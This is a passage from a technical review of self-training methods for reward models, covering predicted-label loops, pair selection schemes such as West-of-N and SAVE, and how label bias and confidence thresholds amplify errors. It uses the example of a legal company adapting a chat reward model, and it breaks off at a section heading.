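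The number of predicted labels used to train Llama3-8B rose from about 51,000 in the first round to 308,000 in the third, because more predictions passed the same threshold as the model became more confident. For Gemma-2B, the added confidence was justified. Before the loop, most of its predicted probabilities were near 0.5, and its predictions were right more often than those probabilities implied. Training on hard labels widens score differences, which is a useful correction for an underconfident model. It would make a chat reward model that starts out overconfident about legal answers more overconfident.

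Labels from the improved reward model also produced a better policy. He et al. used Gemma-2B to label data before and after the loop, then trained a policy on each set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the responses, the policy trained on the earlier labels scored 1.76 and the one trained on the later labels scored 2.29.

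Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B started with labels from the same datasets as their unlabeled pairs, so PairRM is closer to the legal case. Its overall score rose by 12 points, but the categories moved very differently:

| RewardBench category | PairRM before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 53.3 | 43.0 |
| Safety | 39.8 | 88.9 |
| Reasoning | 48.8 | 57.1 |

The entire improvement came from Safety, as the other three categories averaged 64.1 before the loop and 63.9 after it. He and colleagues suggest that PairRM's original training had too few safety examples and that the unlabeled data began to fill the gap. But nobody had marked which of the new responses were safer, and PairRM's initial accuracy on Safety was 39.8%, so it was choosing the wrong response more often than the right one. Training on a hard label only reinforces the model's existing choice on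 that pair, so the reversal probably came through generalization from other kinds of pairs. The method doesn't ensure that this generalization improves accuracy, and on Chat-Hard it made accuracy worse.

PairRM's fall on Chat-Hard matters to the legal company because simpler responses tend to win in that category, while longer ones tend to win in Chat, according to He and colleagues. A model that learns to prefer length would therefore improve on Chat and get worse on Chat-Hard, and PairRM's scores fit that pattern. Llama3-8B improved on both, rising from 40.8 to 59.2 on Chat-Hard. He and colleagues attribute this to its size, but it had also been trained on 43,750 labels from the right datasets, so size may not be the whole explanation. A legal company that looked only at the overall score of a model like PairRM would see a clear success, even though the model might have become worse at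 recognizing short, qualified answers.

### A filter that changes between rounds

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) changes its filter according to which responses the model can currently distinguish. The model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the paper treats this score as the probability that the response is good. At first, the loop keeps a pair only if one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If too few pairs pass (fewer than about 600 on one dataset), the loop switches to keeping pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.3, even if both responses look good or both look bad. If too few pairs pass this second test, training stops.

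The first test is looser than it sounds. Scores of 0.56 and 0.44 pass it, with a gap of only 0.12. Huang and colleagues tried three values for each threshold and chose the least strict one every time, whereas SURF needed a confidence of 0.99. The difference may be due in part to their loss:

loss = max(0, Δ − (r(W) − r(L)))

W is the predicted winner, L is the predicted loser and Δ is the target for the gap between their scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is −1 until the gap reaches Δ, and zero after that. Pairs that the model already separates widely therefore contribute nothing, so a strict confidence threshold, which keeps mostly those pairs, would leave little to train on. This loss also doesn't push the scores apart without limit, as the Bradley-Terry loss does with hard labels.

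Huang and colleagues started each model with 15% of the labels in a dataset and treated the rest as unlabeled. Training on the models' own predicted labels raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points across three models and four datasets. Llama 3 8B rose from 56.9% to 68.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, compared with 70.5% when trained on every label. On UltraFeedback it reached 74.5%, slightly above the 73.9% it reached with every label. The average gain was only 2.4 points on StackOverflow, where 15% of the dataset was already a large amount of data.

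Most of the improvement came in the first round. The second round used the same kind of pairs and added the least, and Llama 2 13B lost accuracy on UltraFeedback. Accuracy rose again in the third round, when the loop switched to the second test. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that easy pairs stop being useful and the model then needs harder ones.

Their paper includes a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes that the first model beats chance and that its confident predictions are right more than half the time, but these assumptions don't guarantee the result. A model that is right on 70% of pairs can easily get worse by training on labels that are right 60% of the time, and Llama 2 13B did get worse in one round. In the legal case, label bias could make even these assumptions false.

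In a smaller experiment closer to the company's position, Huang and colleagues replaced the 15% of human labels on Anthropic's data with labels from GPT-4o, then ran the same loop. The reward model reached 67.6%, only a point below the version that started from human labels, at an estimated cost of a fifth of a cent per pair. So the loop can start from a judge when no human labels exist. But this data covers general helpfulness, where one would expect GPT-4o to agree with human raters, and Huang and colleagues chose their thresholds by measuring accuracy, which requires labels from the domain.

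### Labels with reasons attached

A hard label is a single bit, and the model that trains on it has already produced that bit. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) adds a written explanation to each label. Its reward model is generative, meaning that it writes an assessment of the two responses before choosing the better one. Training it requires assessments as well as labels, but few preference datasets include assessments.

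They therefore train a second model only to explain verdicts, using 40,500 comparisons for which people had written feedback. Given a pair of responses and which one won, the model writes four explanations, and Wang and colleagues keep the one most specific to that pair. They measure specificity by comparing how probable the explanation is with and without the pair as context, so praise that would fit any response scores poorly.

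This model first explains a million labeled pairs, and the initial reward model trains on the explained pairs. The loop then runs for three rounds on questions and answers from Stack Exchange. In each round, the reward model predicts the winners, the second model explains them, and the reward model trains again on all the data so far. Wang and colleagues also take a majority vote over several predictions for each pair. According to the extended version, *GRAM-R²* (2025), each round begins with 750,000 pairs and keeps the 500,000 with the highest confidence.

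Keeping a fixed number of pairs, rather than using a fixed threshold, prevents the training set from growing just because the model has become more confident. Accuracy was lower with 300,000 pairs per round, which left too little data, and with 700,000, which included too many doubtful labels. A developer without labels in the new domain has no comparable way to find the best number.

On RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model notices small differences in content and resists differences in style, the finished model with 8 billion parameters scored 85.7%. A generative model trained on the same million labels, without explanations or Stack Exchange data, scored 79.2%. The extended version takes the method apart:

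| Version | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.7 |
| Reward model writes its own explanations in the loop | 84.1 |
| No million labeled pairs | 82.6 |
| Predicted labels without explanations | 80.4 |
| Generative model on the labeled pairs only | 79.2 |

Without explanations, the version that self-trains on Stack Exchange is only 1.2 points above the model that never saw those pairs, so most of the improvement depends on the explanations. This is expected from the gradient, because the explanations come from a model that learned from human reasoning and so contain information that the reward model's own verdicts do not. The version without the million labeled pairs still benefited from that human feedback.

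The drawback for the legal company is that the second model writes a justification for whatever verdict it receives. If the chat reward model wrongly picks the tenant's five-paragraph answer, the second model will write a plausible explanation of how thorough that answer is, and the student will learn both the error and the explanation. However, the finished model adapted well to new labels. After training on 1,000 human comparisons about science and engineering, it was 17.1 points more accurate than a plain language model trained on the same comparisons.

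### Agreement in place of a threshold

A generative reward model can give different verdicts on the same pair of responses, A and B, across runs. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to build the labels. It runs the model eight times on each pair, counts a verdict for B as +1 and a verdict for A as −1, and takes the average. It then adds the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training. A positive total gives the label "B wins", a negative total gives "A wins", and a pair with a total of zero is left out for now.

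Suppose three of the eight current verdicts favor B and five favor A. Counting B as +1 and A as −1, they average −0.25. If three of the pair's four earlier labels favored B, those average +0.5. The total is +0.25, so the label stays B even though most current verdicts favor A. The model then receives a reward for each verdict that matches the label and a penalty for each that does not. A matching verdict earns a small bonus if its explanation is similar to the others.

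Across five benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own predicted labels improved from an average of 70.9% to 73.5%. The same model trained on human labels reached 72.5%. Without the history of earlier labels, the average was 70.4%, lower than before training. The share of correct labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training, and removing the wrong ones changed the final score only slightly, from 73.5% to 73.3%.

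Human labels helped choose the training pairs, although Liang and colleagues present this as training without human feedback. They removed every pair that the starting model judged correctly all eight times. A developer with no labels could only remove pairs with eight identical verdicts, which would also discard the pairs the model consistently got wrong. Agreement between verdicts doesn't reveal label bias either, since a model that always favors the longer legal answer will give the same verdict every time.

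### A new domain without preference labels

In the experiments so far, the reward model was tested on general benchmarks or on more data of the kind it started with. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) covers the legal company's situation, with preference labels in a source domain and only prompts and responses in the new one. It tests three changes of domain: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusing help with cybercrime to refusing help with violence.

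Karouzos and colleagues mainly study the policy, which they train in two stages. The policy first learns to imitate given responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then goes through preference training. They vary the domain of the data in each stage. Some policies are trained only on source data. Others imitate responses from the new domain, or from both domains, before training on source preferences. The rest use predicted labels from the new domain in both stages.

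To make these predicted labels, Karouzos and colleagues have a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write three responses to each prompt in the new domain. They label all three as better than the response already in the dataset, without using a reward model, the loop or a confidence filter. As a check, they had GPT-5-nano compare 200 pairs for each of two tasks, and it preferred the Llama model's response in about 97% of them. The final results for those tasks also come from GPT-5-nano's judgments. On a sample of questions and answers, GPT-5-nano agreed with individual people 62% to 80% of the time, roughly as often as the people agreed with each other.

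The table shows the results of moving a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters to news. The win rate is the percentage of articles for which the judge preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary. The preference stage uses DPO.

| Responses to imitate | Preference labels | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit, human | 58.1 |
| News | Reddit, human | 56.8 |
| Reddit and news | Reddit, human | 68.5 |
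| Reddit, by the large model | Reddit, predicted | 62.9 |
| News, by the large model | News, predicted | 78.5 |
| News, by the large model | none | 83.4 |

Labels from the new domain helped much more than labels of the same kind from the old one. Switching the large model's data from Reddit to news raised the win rate by 15.6 points, while replacing the human Reddit data with the large model's had raised it by only 4.8. The amount of news data made little difference. With a tenth of it, the policy in the last row scored 83.7 and the DPO policy scored 77.1.

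The last row complicates the case for predicted labels, because imitating the large model's summaries gave a win rate of 83.4 and adding the preference labels lowered it. Karouzos and colleagues also trained a reward model on the same labels and used it for reinforcement learning, which gave 80.2. For this policy, the benefit came from imitating the stronger model. The other policy in the study, OLMo-3-7B, did slightly better on news with DPO than with imitation alone, but on the violence prompts DPO reduced its share of safe responses from 95.6% to 63.1%.

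The gains in quality came with a large loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each article and scored how much they differed in meaning, with 0 meaning no difference. Policies that imitated Reddit summaries scored 0.46, and further training on Reddit preferences with DPO lowered this to 0.24. With predicted labels from the news domain, both imitation and DPO scored 0.07. Reinforcement learning with a reward model kept more variety, scoring 0.22 to 0.25 depending on the algorithm. Some uniformity is harmless or even useful in news summaries, but it is a more serious problem where users want different ideas.

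The summaries were uniform partly because some followed a template. They opened with "The article discusses" and then gave the author's arguments or recommendations, whether the article was about food trends, a Greek island or football technology. About 10% of the DPO policy's summaries followed this template, close to the large model's rate, compared with only 0.2% of the human references. A reward model trained on such pairs could get many labels right by recognizing the large model's phrasing, without learning what makes a good summary.

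The judge did not penalize the template, and it also missed a mismatch of style in the cooking answers. Policies trained on engineering preferences tended to discuss roast turkey in terms of heat and fat. The standard judge rated these answers helpful and gave the DPO policy trained only on engineering data a win rate of 61.5. When Karouzos and colleagues instructed the judge to consider what cooks expect from an answer, that policy's win rate fell to 57.6, while the win rate of the policy trained with predicted cooking labels rose from 75.5 to 79.0. A legal company that checks its student with a general judge could miss the same kind of error.

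## Choosing which responses to compare

The legal company may have only tenants' questions in the new domain. In that case, a language model, usually the policy in training, has to write the answers, and the company can choose which two to pair. That choice affects how often the predicted labels are right and what the student learns from them.

### The best and worst of N

Pace and colleagues pair the best and the worst of N responses, hence the name West-of-N. Their method has five steps:

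1. Train a teacher on the preference labels that exist.
2. For each unlabeled prompt, have the policy write N responses. The main experiments used 64.
3. Use the teacher to find the best and the worst response, and label the best as the winner.
4. Optionally, drop pairs if the teacher's confidence is low or the policy was unlikely to write the responses.
5. Train the student on equal numbers of these pairs and the original labeled ones.

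The teacher in these experiments reads two responses together and picks one, so it produces no scores to sort by. Comparing every pair of the 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons. Pace and colleagues instead run a knockout tournament of 94 comparisons, in which winners are compared with winners and losers with losers until one of each remains.

One test used a collection of Reddit summaries with about 64,000 human comparisons. Half of the comparisons served as labels, and the posts from the other half served as unlabeled prompts. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people on held-out pairs and how well it selected summaries. To measure selection, each reward model picked the best of 64 new summaries, and a separate model trained on held-out human comparisons judged whether that pick beat a single summary from the policy.

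| Pairs added to the human labels | Accuracy on human pairs | Win rate of the selected summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two random responses | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Best and a random response | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Best and worst | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Training on random pairs made the reward model slightly worse. Two summaries from the same policy are often about equally good, so the teacher's label is close to a guess. With hard labels, the least confident predictions also have the largest effect on training. The best and worst of 64 sampled summaries differ much more in quality. When Pace and colleagues had GPT-4 check the labels, the share judged correct rose with N, the number of summaries sampled, and exceeded the share for human labels given by confident raters.

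West-of-N raised the student's accuracy on this dataset to 72.5%, which only matched its teacher's accuracy on human pairs. A model that sees both responses together can be more accurate than one that scores each response alone, but reinforcement learning needs the second kind. The method helped less where the teacher was weaker, as on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, where the teacher got 66.9% of pairs right.

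Pace and colleagues also tried the method with no human labels, starting from an AI judge's labels of Reddit summaries, and got results similar to those from human labels. But a general judge probably agrees with ordinary raters on this task, as in Huang and colleagues' test starting from GPT-4o's labels.

### Responses from the current policy

Other models had written most of the summaries in the human comparisons, and the policy gave those summaries a far lower probability than its own. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward model has to score what the policy writes. West-of-N trains the reward model on the policy's own responses, which Pace and colleagues think is why it raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points across their datasets, when earlier work had gained only about one point from doubling the human data. On-policy responses are not enough by themselves, since the random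 pairs also came from the policy.

Both optional filters improved accuracy on human comparisons. Dropping the pairs with the least confident labels improved it more, but dropping the pairs that the policy was least likely to write led the reward model to pick better summaries.

Repeating the procedure widened this difference. After reinforcement learning, the new policy wrote fresh summaries, the latest reward model scored them as the teacher, and a new student trained on the best and worst. The student's accuracy on human pairs fell, but the quality of the summaries it selected kept improving. This is probably because each round fits the student more closely to the current policy's high-scoring summaries, which differ from the summaries in the human test pairs.

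A company that only needs to score its own assistant's answers might accept that trade. But falling accuracy on old comparisons could also mean the labels are drifting from what people want. Pace and colleagues had separate raters to check the selected summaries, but the legal company has no such check until lawyers start comparing answers.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

Pace and colleagues support West-of-N with a theorem. It assumes that, for every pair of responses, the teacher's predicted probability that one beats the other is within ε of the probability that a person would prefer it. Then, as N grows, the label on the best and worst responses is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

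The proof compares the selected pair with any other two responses, A and B, that the policy could write:

H(best, worst) ≥ T(best, worst) − ε ≥ T(A, B) − ε ≥ H(A, B) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the teacher's error. The middle step holds because the best and worst responses are the pair with the most confident label. A and B can be any pair, including the one on which people agree most, and the proof assumes that H is 1 for that pair.

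This assumes, as the theorem does not, that in some pair of responses one is certain to be preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, no finite difference in scores gives a probability of exactly 1. If the policy's answers to a question are all fairly similar, the largest difference in people's scores might be 1.4, which gives a preference probability of 0.80. The guarantee is then 0.80 − 2ε, which for ε = 0.1 is 0.60 instead of the theorem's 0.80.

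The limit on the teacher's error is a bigger problem in a new domain. The chat reward model gives the tenant's long answer a probability of 0.80. If four lawyers in five would prefer the short one, H is 0.20 and ε is at least 0.60, so 1 − 2ε is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even when some pair has a certain winner, ε must be below 0.25 for the guarantee to be better than a coin toss. The limit on the error must also hold for every pair, so one badly misjudged pair is enough to violate it, and high average accuracy on a test set is weak evidence that it holds.

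Pace and colleagues also assume that the labels used to train the teacher reflect the same preferences people would have about the new pairs. That was reasonable when the two sets were halves of one Reddit dataset, but it isn't when chat raters labeled the training data and lawyers would judge the new pairs.

### How extremes select the teacher's errors

A teacher's score is the score people would give plus an error. Choosing the highest total favors responses that are good, but it also favors responses that the teacher overestimates. Choosing the lowest favors those it underestimates. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the tenant's question:

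| Answer | Lawyers' score | Teacher's error | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and confident | 0.3 | +1.6 | 1.9 |
| Clear but incomplete | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Vague | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| Short and qualified | 1.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

West-of-N pairs the first answer with the last and labels the first as the winner. This label is wrong, and the teacher's scores overestimate the first answer the most and underestimate the last the most. The confidence filter would keep this pair because it has the largest difference in the teacher's scores. The likelihood filter would probably keep it too if the policy often writes in both styles.

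West-of-N's extreme pairs make labels more accurate if the teacher is right on more than half of random pairs, and less accurate if it is right on fewer than half. Suppose that the teacher's and lawyers' scores for the answers to a question follow a joint normal distribution. A teacher that is right on 60% of random pairs would then be right on about 86% of pairs made from the answers it scores best and worst out of 64, while one that is right on 40% would fall to about 14%. Accuracy below 50% does occur in practice, as with PairRM on RewardBench's Safety category.

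A larger N makes the selection more extreme and so increases the risk of overoptimization, though Pace and colleagues saw no decline up to N = 64. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 84 policies trained with DPO on different choices of pairs. Policies did best when the losing response scored about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than when it was the lowest-scoring one. Pairs with nearly equal scores also did badly. These results are for policies, though, and a reward model might respond differently.

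### Grading responses against an expected score

The best and worst responses may also be equally good, and West-of-N still declares a winner. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, avoid this with a method called SAVE, which continues to train the reward model while the policy trains. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses. A second output layer on the reward model predicts the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt, known as the value. Each response then gets an advantage:

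advantage = score − value

SAVE counts responses above the value as good and those below it as bad, and leaves out any that are too close to the value. At first the advantage must be at least 1.1 in either direction, but this threshold falls to zero by the middle of training. The reward model learns to score the good responses above the value and the bad ones below it, without ranking the good ones against each other. If all the responses to a prompt fall on the same side of the value, the reward model does not train on that prompt.

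One prompt asks for the topic of a passage about early color film. The lowest-scoring response was "Color cinematography", at 7.469, and the highest was "Color motion-picture photography", at 7.719. Both are correct, so pairing them would train the reward model to prefer one phrasing over the other for no good reason. The value for this prompt was 5.375, so SAVE counts both as good and has no bad response to pair with them.

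Wang and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which averaged 76.0 on six benchmarks. SAVE raised the average to 76.7 with responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and to 77.3 with responses from a newer 4-billion-parameter one. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, much as West-of-N does, gave averages of 76.0 and 76.1. A fresh policy trained with the better SAVE model had a win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare answers and corrects for their length. A policy trained with the original reward model had a win rate of 51.7%.

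These gains are small. Training the original model further on existing labeled data alone brought its score to 76.4. On PPE Preference, the benchmark that most directly tests agreement with human preferences, the score fell from 68.4 to 67.5 with the first policy and rose to 68.6 with the second.

It is also unclear why the learned value works so well. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with the actual average score of the 16 responses, the benchmark average fell sharply to about 69. Yet training moves the value toward that average. In the color film example, the value was more than two points below every response's score. A perfectly accurate value would have fallen between the scores, so some of the equally good responses would have been labeled good and others bad. The method may therefore depend on the value being a rough estimate.

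SAVE should reduce the number of arbitrary labels in the legal company's data. It would not correct a bias toward longer responses, because the score and the value both come from the same reward model.

### Scores from the policy itself

A policy trained on preferences can also act as its own teacher. Preference training raises the probability of writing responses like the preferred ones, so the size of the change can serve as a score:

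score(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y, π₀(y) is the probability under an earlier reference model, and β is a constant from DPO training, often 0.1. With β = 0.1, if training raised A's log-probability by 14 more than B's, A's score is 1.4 higher than B's, and the Bradley-Terry formula again gives A a probability of 0.80.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, used this score to extend a small set of labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy on 2,000 labeled pairs from UltraFeedback, 3.3% of the dataset. They then generated two responses from the policy to each of 8,000 new prompts, labeled the higher-scoring one as the winner, and trained the policy on these pairs. Two more rounds used 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

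| Source of the new labels | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| The policy, prompted to act as judge | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| PairRM, a separate reward model | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| The policy's own scores | 19.9 | 14.4 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that PairRM fell behind because it stayed fixed while the policy's responses moved away from its training data. The two methods performed about equally after the first round and PairRM fell behind in the second, which fits that explanation. But the advantage over PairRM shrinks from 10.4 points to 2.5 after correcting for length, so much of the apparent improvement may come from longer responses.

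This method keeps every random pair, although doing so lowered accuracy on the Reddit summaries. The results do not conflict, because Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the policy, not the accuracy of its scores. They also soften the least confident 10% of labels, giving the predicted winner 0.9 instead of 1, to limit the damage if those labels are wrong. To find those labels, they approximate a policy with more preference training by extrapolating from the reference model through the current policy. Softening raised the win rate from 19.9% to 21.1%, and the length-corrected rate from 14.4% to 15.4%.

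The method can start without any preference labels. Kim and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Mistral model as the policy and its untuned version as the reference, so the first scores reflected whatever instruction tuning had changed. The win rate rose from 6.3% to 9.8%, and the length-corrected rate from 10.1% to 11.6%. The legal company could do the same with its chat assistant and base model, but responses that chat training had made more likely would score higher.

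*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's scores more selectively. It keeps the 70% of existing labeled pairs with the widest score difference between winner and loser. The policy also writes new responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones are paired, as in West-of-N. The standard mix is 70% original pairs and 30% generated ones. From the third round on, the score is a weighted average over the last two rounds, so one round's bias is less likely to determine the selection.

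On one set of instructions, a 1.1-billion-parameter policy trained with SeRA beat its starting version 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% for repeated DPO without the selection. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, SeRA's standard mix did slightly worse than repeated DPO, at 86.9% against 89.0%. Its result rose to 92.7% with about twice as many generated pairs as the original dataset contained, but dropped slightly with three times as many. Ko and colleagues attribute the drop to possible bias in the policy's scores and less varied responses.

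Training on generated pairs alone worked less well than training on a mix of generated and original pairs. Ko and colleagues suggest that generated pairs lack information that the original ones contain. The legal company has no original legal pairs to mix in. It could use chat comparisons instead, but they would bring back the chat raters' preferences.

### Labels from how the responses were made

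A developer can also ask a model for a good response and a worse one, then label the pair according to those instructions instead of having a teacher judge it.

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) adds contrasting descriptions to the same prompt. One version asks for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one, and the response to the first is automatically labeled as preferred. The two versions are otherwise as similar as possible, so the responses differ mainly in the quality being compared. The legal company could request one answer that states what it depends on and another that sounds certain.

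The baseline was ordinary AI feedback, which compares two responses to the same prompt. The table shows how often the resulting reward models matched human preferences on 2,000 comparisons per task. The 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models are the LLaMA models that generated the data.

| Labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, 7 billion | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| Contrasting prompts, 7 billion | 52.4 | 64.4 |
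| AI feedback, 30 billion | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| Contrasting prompts, 30 billion | 55.9 | 66.7 |

Contrasting prompts were better every time, although 52.4% is close to chance. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the responses, Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting responses and had the LLaMA model judge them afterwards. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With the larger model, that fell to 55%, and for story outlines GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the new labels 64% of the time. The small model was better at writing two different responses than at judging which was better, but the larger model was a useful judge.

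A model may also fail to follow the instruction. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the response to the positive prompt isn't always better and adds a score to measure the difference. Pace and colleagues object that contrasting prompts produce responses unlike those the policy normally generates. In their experiments, West-of-N improved reward models more than RLCD did.

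*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) makes the losing response harder to spot. A language model answers the original instruction, then writes a related instruction with a different meaning and answers that too. The second answer is used as the losing response because it is fluent and competent but answers the wrong question. For the tenant, it might be a careful explanation of when a landlord may raise the rent.

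The judge trained on these pairs writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It produces 15 assessments of each pair, and one whose verdict matches the known label goes into the training set. If none matches, the pair is left out for that round. Because the label comes from how the pair was made, this filter can reject a verdict the judge gives every time, which a confidence threshold cannot do.

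After five rounds of training on reasoning questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rose from 75.4 to 88.3 on RewardBench, and from 58.9 to 84.2 on its Chat-Hard category. After one round, altering the instruction gave a RewardBench score of 83.8, while asking directly for a bad answer gave 80.7. Agreement with people on MT-Bench barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.9%. On HelpSteer2, another dataset with human ratings, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The large gain on RewardBench therefore overstates how much closer the judge came to human preferences.

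*Self-Taught Evaluators* also mixed the constructed pairs with HelpSteer2's human-labeled ones in different proportions. These are RewardBench scores after one round:

| Constructed to human-labeled | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed only | 83.5 | 70.6 |
| 5 to 1 | 85.8 | 72.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 83.3 | 68.9 |
| 1 to 1 | 84.2 | 68.1 |
| 1 to 2 | 85.8 | 71.1 |
| 1 to 5 | 84.7 | 68.1 |
| Human-labeled only | 85.6 | 70.0 |

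The best mixtures are only 0.2 points above human labels alone, and the scores rise and fall with no clear pattern. Differences between training runs could easily explain this, so the table gives no reason to prefer one ratio over another.

Altered instructions would train the legal company's judge to detect answers that miss the question. The tenant's two answers both address the question, so this training would not help the judge choose between them. Contrasting prompts could help, because the company can name the quality it wants, if it knows what lawyers value. The company could also have a judge check each pair and drop those where the verdict contradicts the prompts. But a judge that favors confident answers would then remove many of the pairs that teach caution.

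## How a model's errors grow when it grades its own outputs

Two sets of predicted labels can both be 80% correct and still produce very different reward models, depending on whether the wrong labels are scattered across all kinds of pairs or concentrated in one kind. Scattered errors mainly slow training. Concentrated errors train a wrong preference into the reward model, and that preference can grow stronger when the model labels the next round of training data, and again when a policy is trained against it.

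### Random error and label bias

Suppose a share p of lawyers would pick answer A over answer B, and some accident reverses each label with probability e, whatever the answers contain. A label can then favor A in two ways. Either a lawyer would pick A and the label stays as it is, or a lawyer would pick B and the accident reverses the label:

P(label favors A) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

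With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, this gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. A student with enough of these labels learns that A wins 68% of the time, so the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. The order stays the same for any p as long as e is below one half, because 1 − 2e is then positive. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it the student learns the reverse order.

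Random error therefore increases the number of labels needed. In this example, it reduces the distance from an even split to 0.18, down from 0.30. The number of labels needed to detect a preference is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that distance, so the company would need about 2.8 times as many. It can afford them when each label costs a fraction of a cent.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show how much random error a reward model can tolerate. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. In one version, the higher-scoring response always won. In another, they drew each winner at random with its Bradley-Terry probability, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. With these noisy labels, results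 still improved with more data along a curve of the same shape, although the fit was slightly looser. These reversals do less harm than a uniform e would, because they fall mostly on pairs with similar scores, where a wrong label matters least.

Label bias behaves differently. If one lawyer in five would choose the tenant's long answer, p is 0.2. If the chat reward model predicts 0.8 instead, e + (1 − 2e) × 0.2 must equal 0.8, which happens only when e is 1, so on pairs like this one the model in effect reverses every lawyer's preference.

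Suppose 200 of 1,000 legal pairs have wrong labels. If the errors are spread evenly across all kinds of pairs, the error rate e is 0.2 for each kind, and the student can still learn which answers are better. If the errors are all on the 200 pairs that compare a long answer with a short, qualified one, e is 1 for those pairs and 0 for the other 800, so the student learns to prefer longer answers. The labels are 80% accurate in both cases. Another 10,000 labels from the same teacher would only make the student's estimate of the teacher's preferences more precise. The company needs labels from lawyers to tell which case it is in, or to correct for the bias statistically.

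A model's errors are also rarely random. A fixed reward model gives the same pair the same label every time. Its errors act like random ones only if the student can't learn the pattern behind them. A student built like its teacher often can, because the teacher computed its labels from the same text.

### How a confidence threshold keeps the wrong labels

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls it confirmation bias when a network overfits to its own incorrect labels. Each round of training makes the network more confident in those labels and harder to change.

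A confidence threshold is supposed to remove doubtful labels before this happens. Suppose the chat reward model labels 1,000 legal pairs. In 300 of them, a long, confident answer faces a short, qualified one, and lawyers would always choose the short one. These are invented figures for a threshold of 0.8:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Wrong labels | Labels kept | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
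| Length and caution do not conflict | 700 | 140 | 300 | 30 |
| Long and confident against short and qualified | 300 | 270 | 240 | 240 |
| All | 1,000 | 410 | 540 | 270 |

On the first kind of pair, the threshold cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%. On the second kind, the feature that misleads the teacher also makes it confident. Over the whole set, filtering raises the share of wrong labels from 41% to 50%.

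The student then trains on these 540 labels as if lawyers had supplied them. The 30 scattered errors have little in common, so their effects partly cancel, and the student may label some of those pairs correctly in the next round. The other 240 errors all favor the longer answer, so they push the same weights in the same direction. As the student grows more confident in long answers, similar pairs that fell just below the threshold in the first round pass it in the next. The bias grows even if the tenants' questions and the lawyers' preferences stay the same.

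Soft labels would preserve the error without amplifying it, because they don't train the student to be more confident than its teacher. Arazo and colleagues also found that soft labels worked better than hard ones in image classification.

Arazo and colleagues measured confirmation bias on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 true labels, plain self-training had an error rate of 11.4%. Mixup, which discourages overconfidence by training on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion, cut it to 7.2%. But with only 500 true labels, the error rate with mixup was 32.1%. A batch of 100 images then contained about one true label, so the predicted labels dominated the loss. To address this, they required a minimum number of truly labeled images in every batch.

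*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias gets worse as true labels become scarcer, and that starting training with more accurate predicted labels reduces it. Both studies concern images, but the loss has the same imbalance for preference pairs. The legal company has no lawyers' labels to put in its batches, and adding chat raters' labels would strengthen the preference for length.

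### When a policy trains against the reward model

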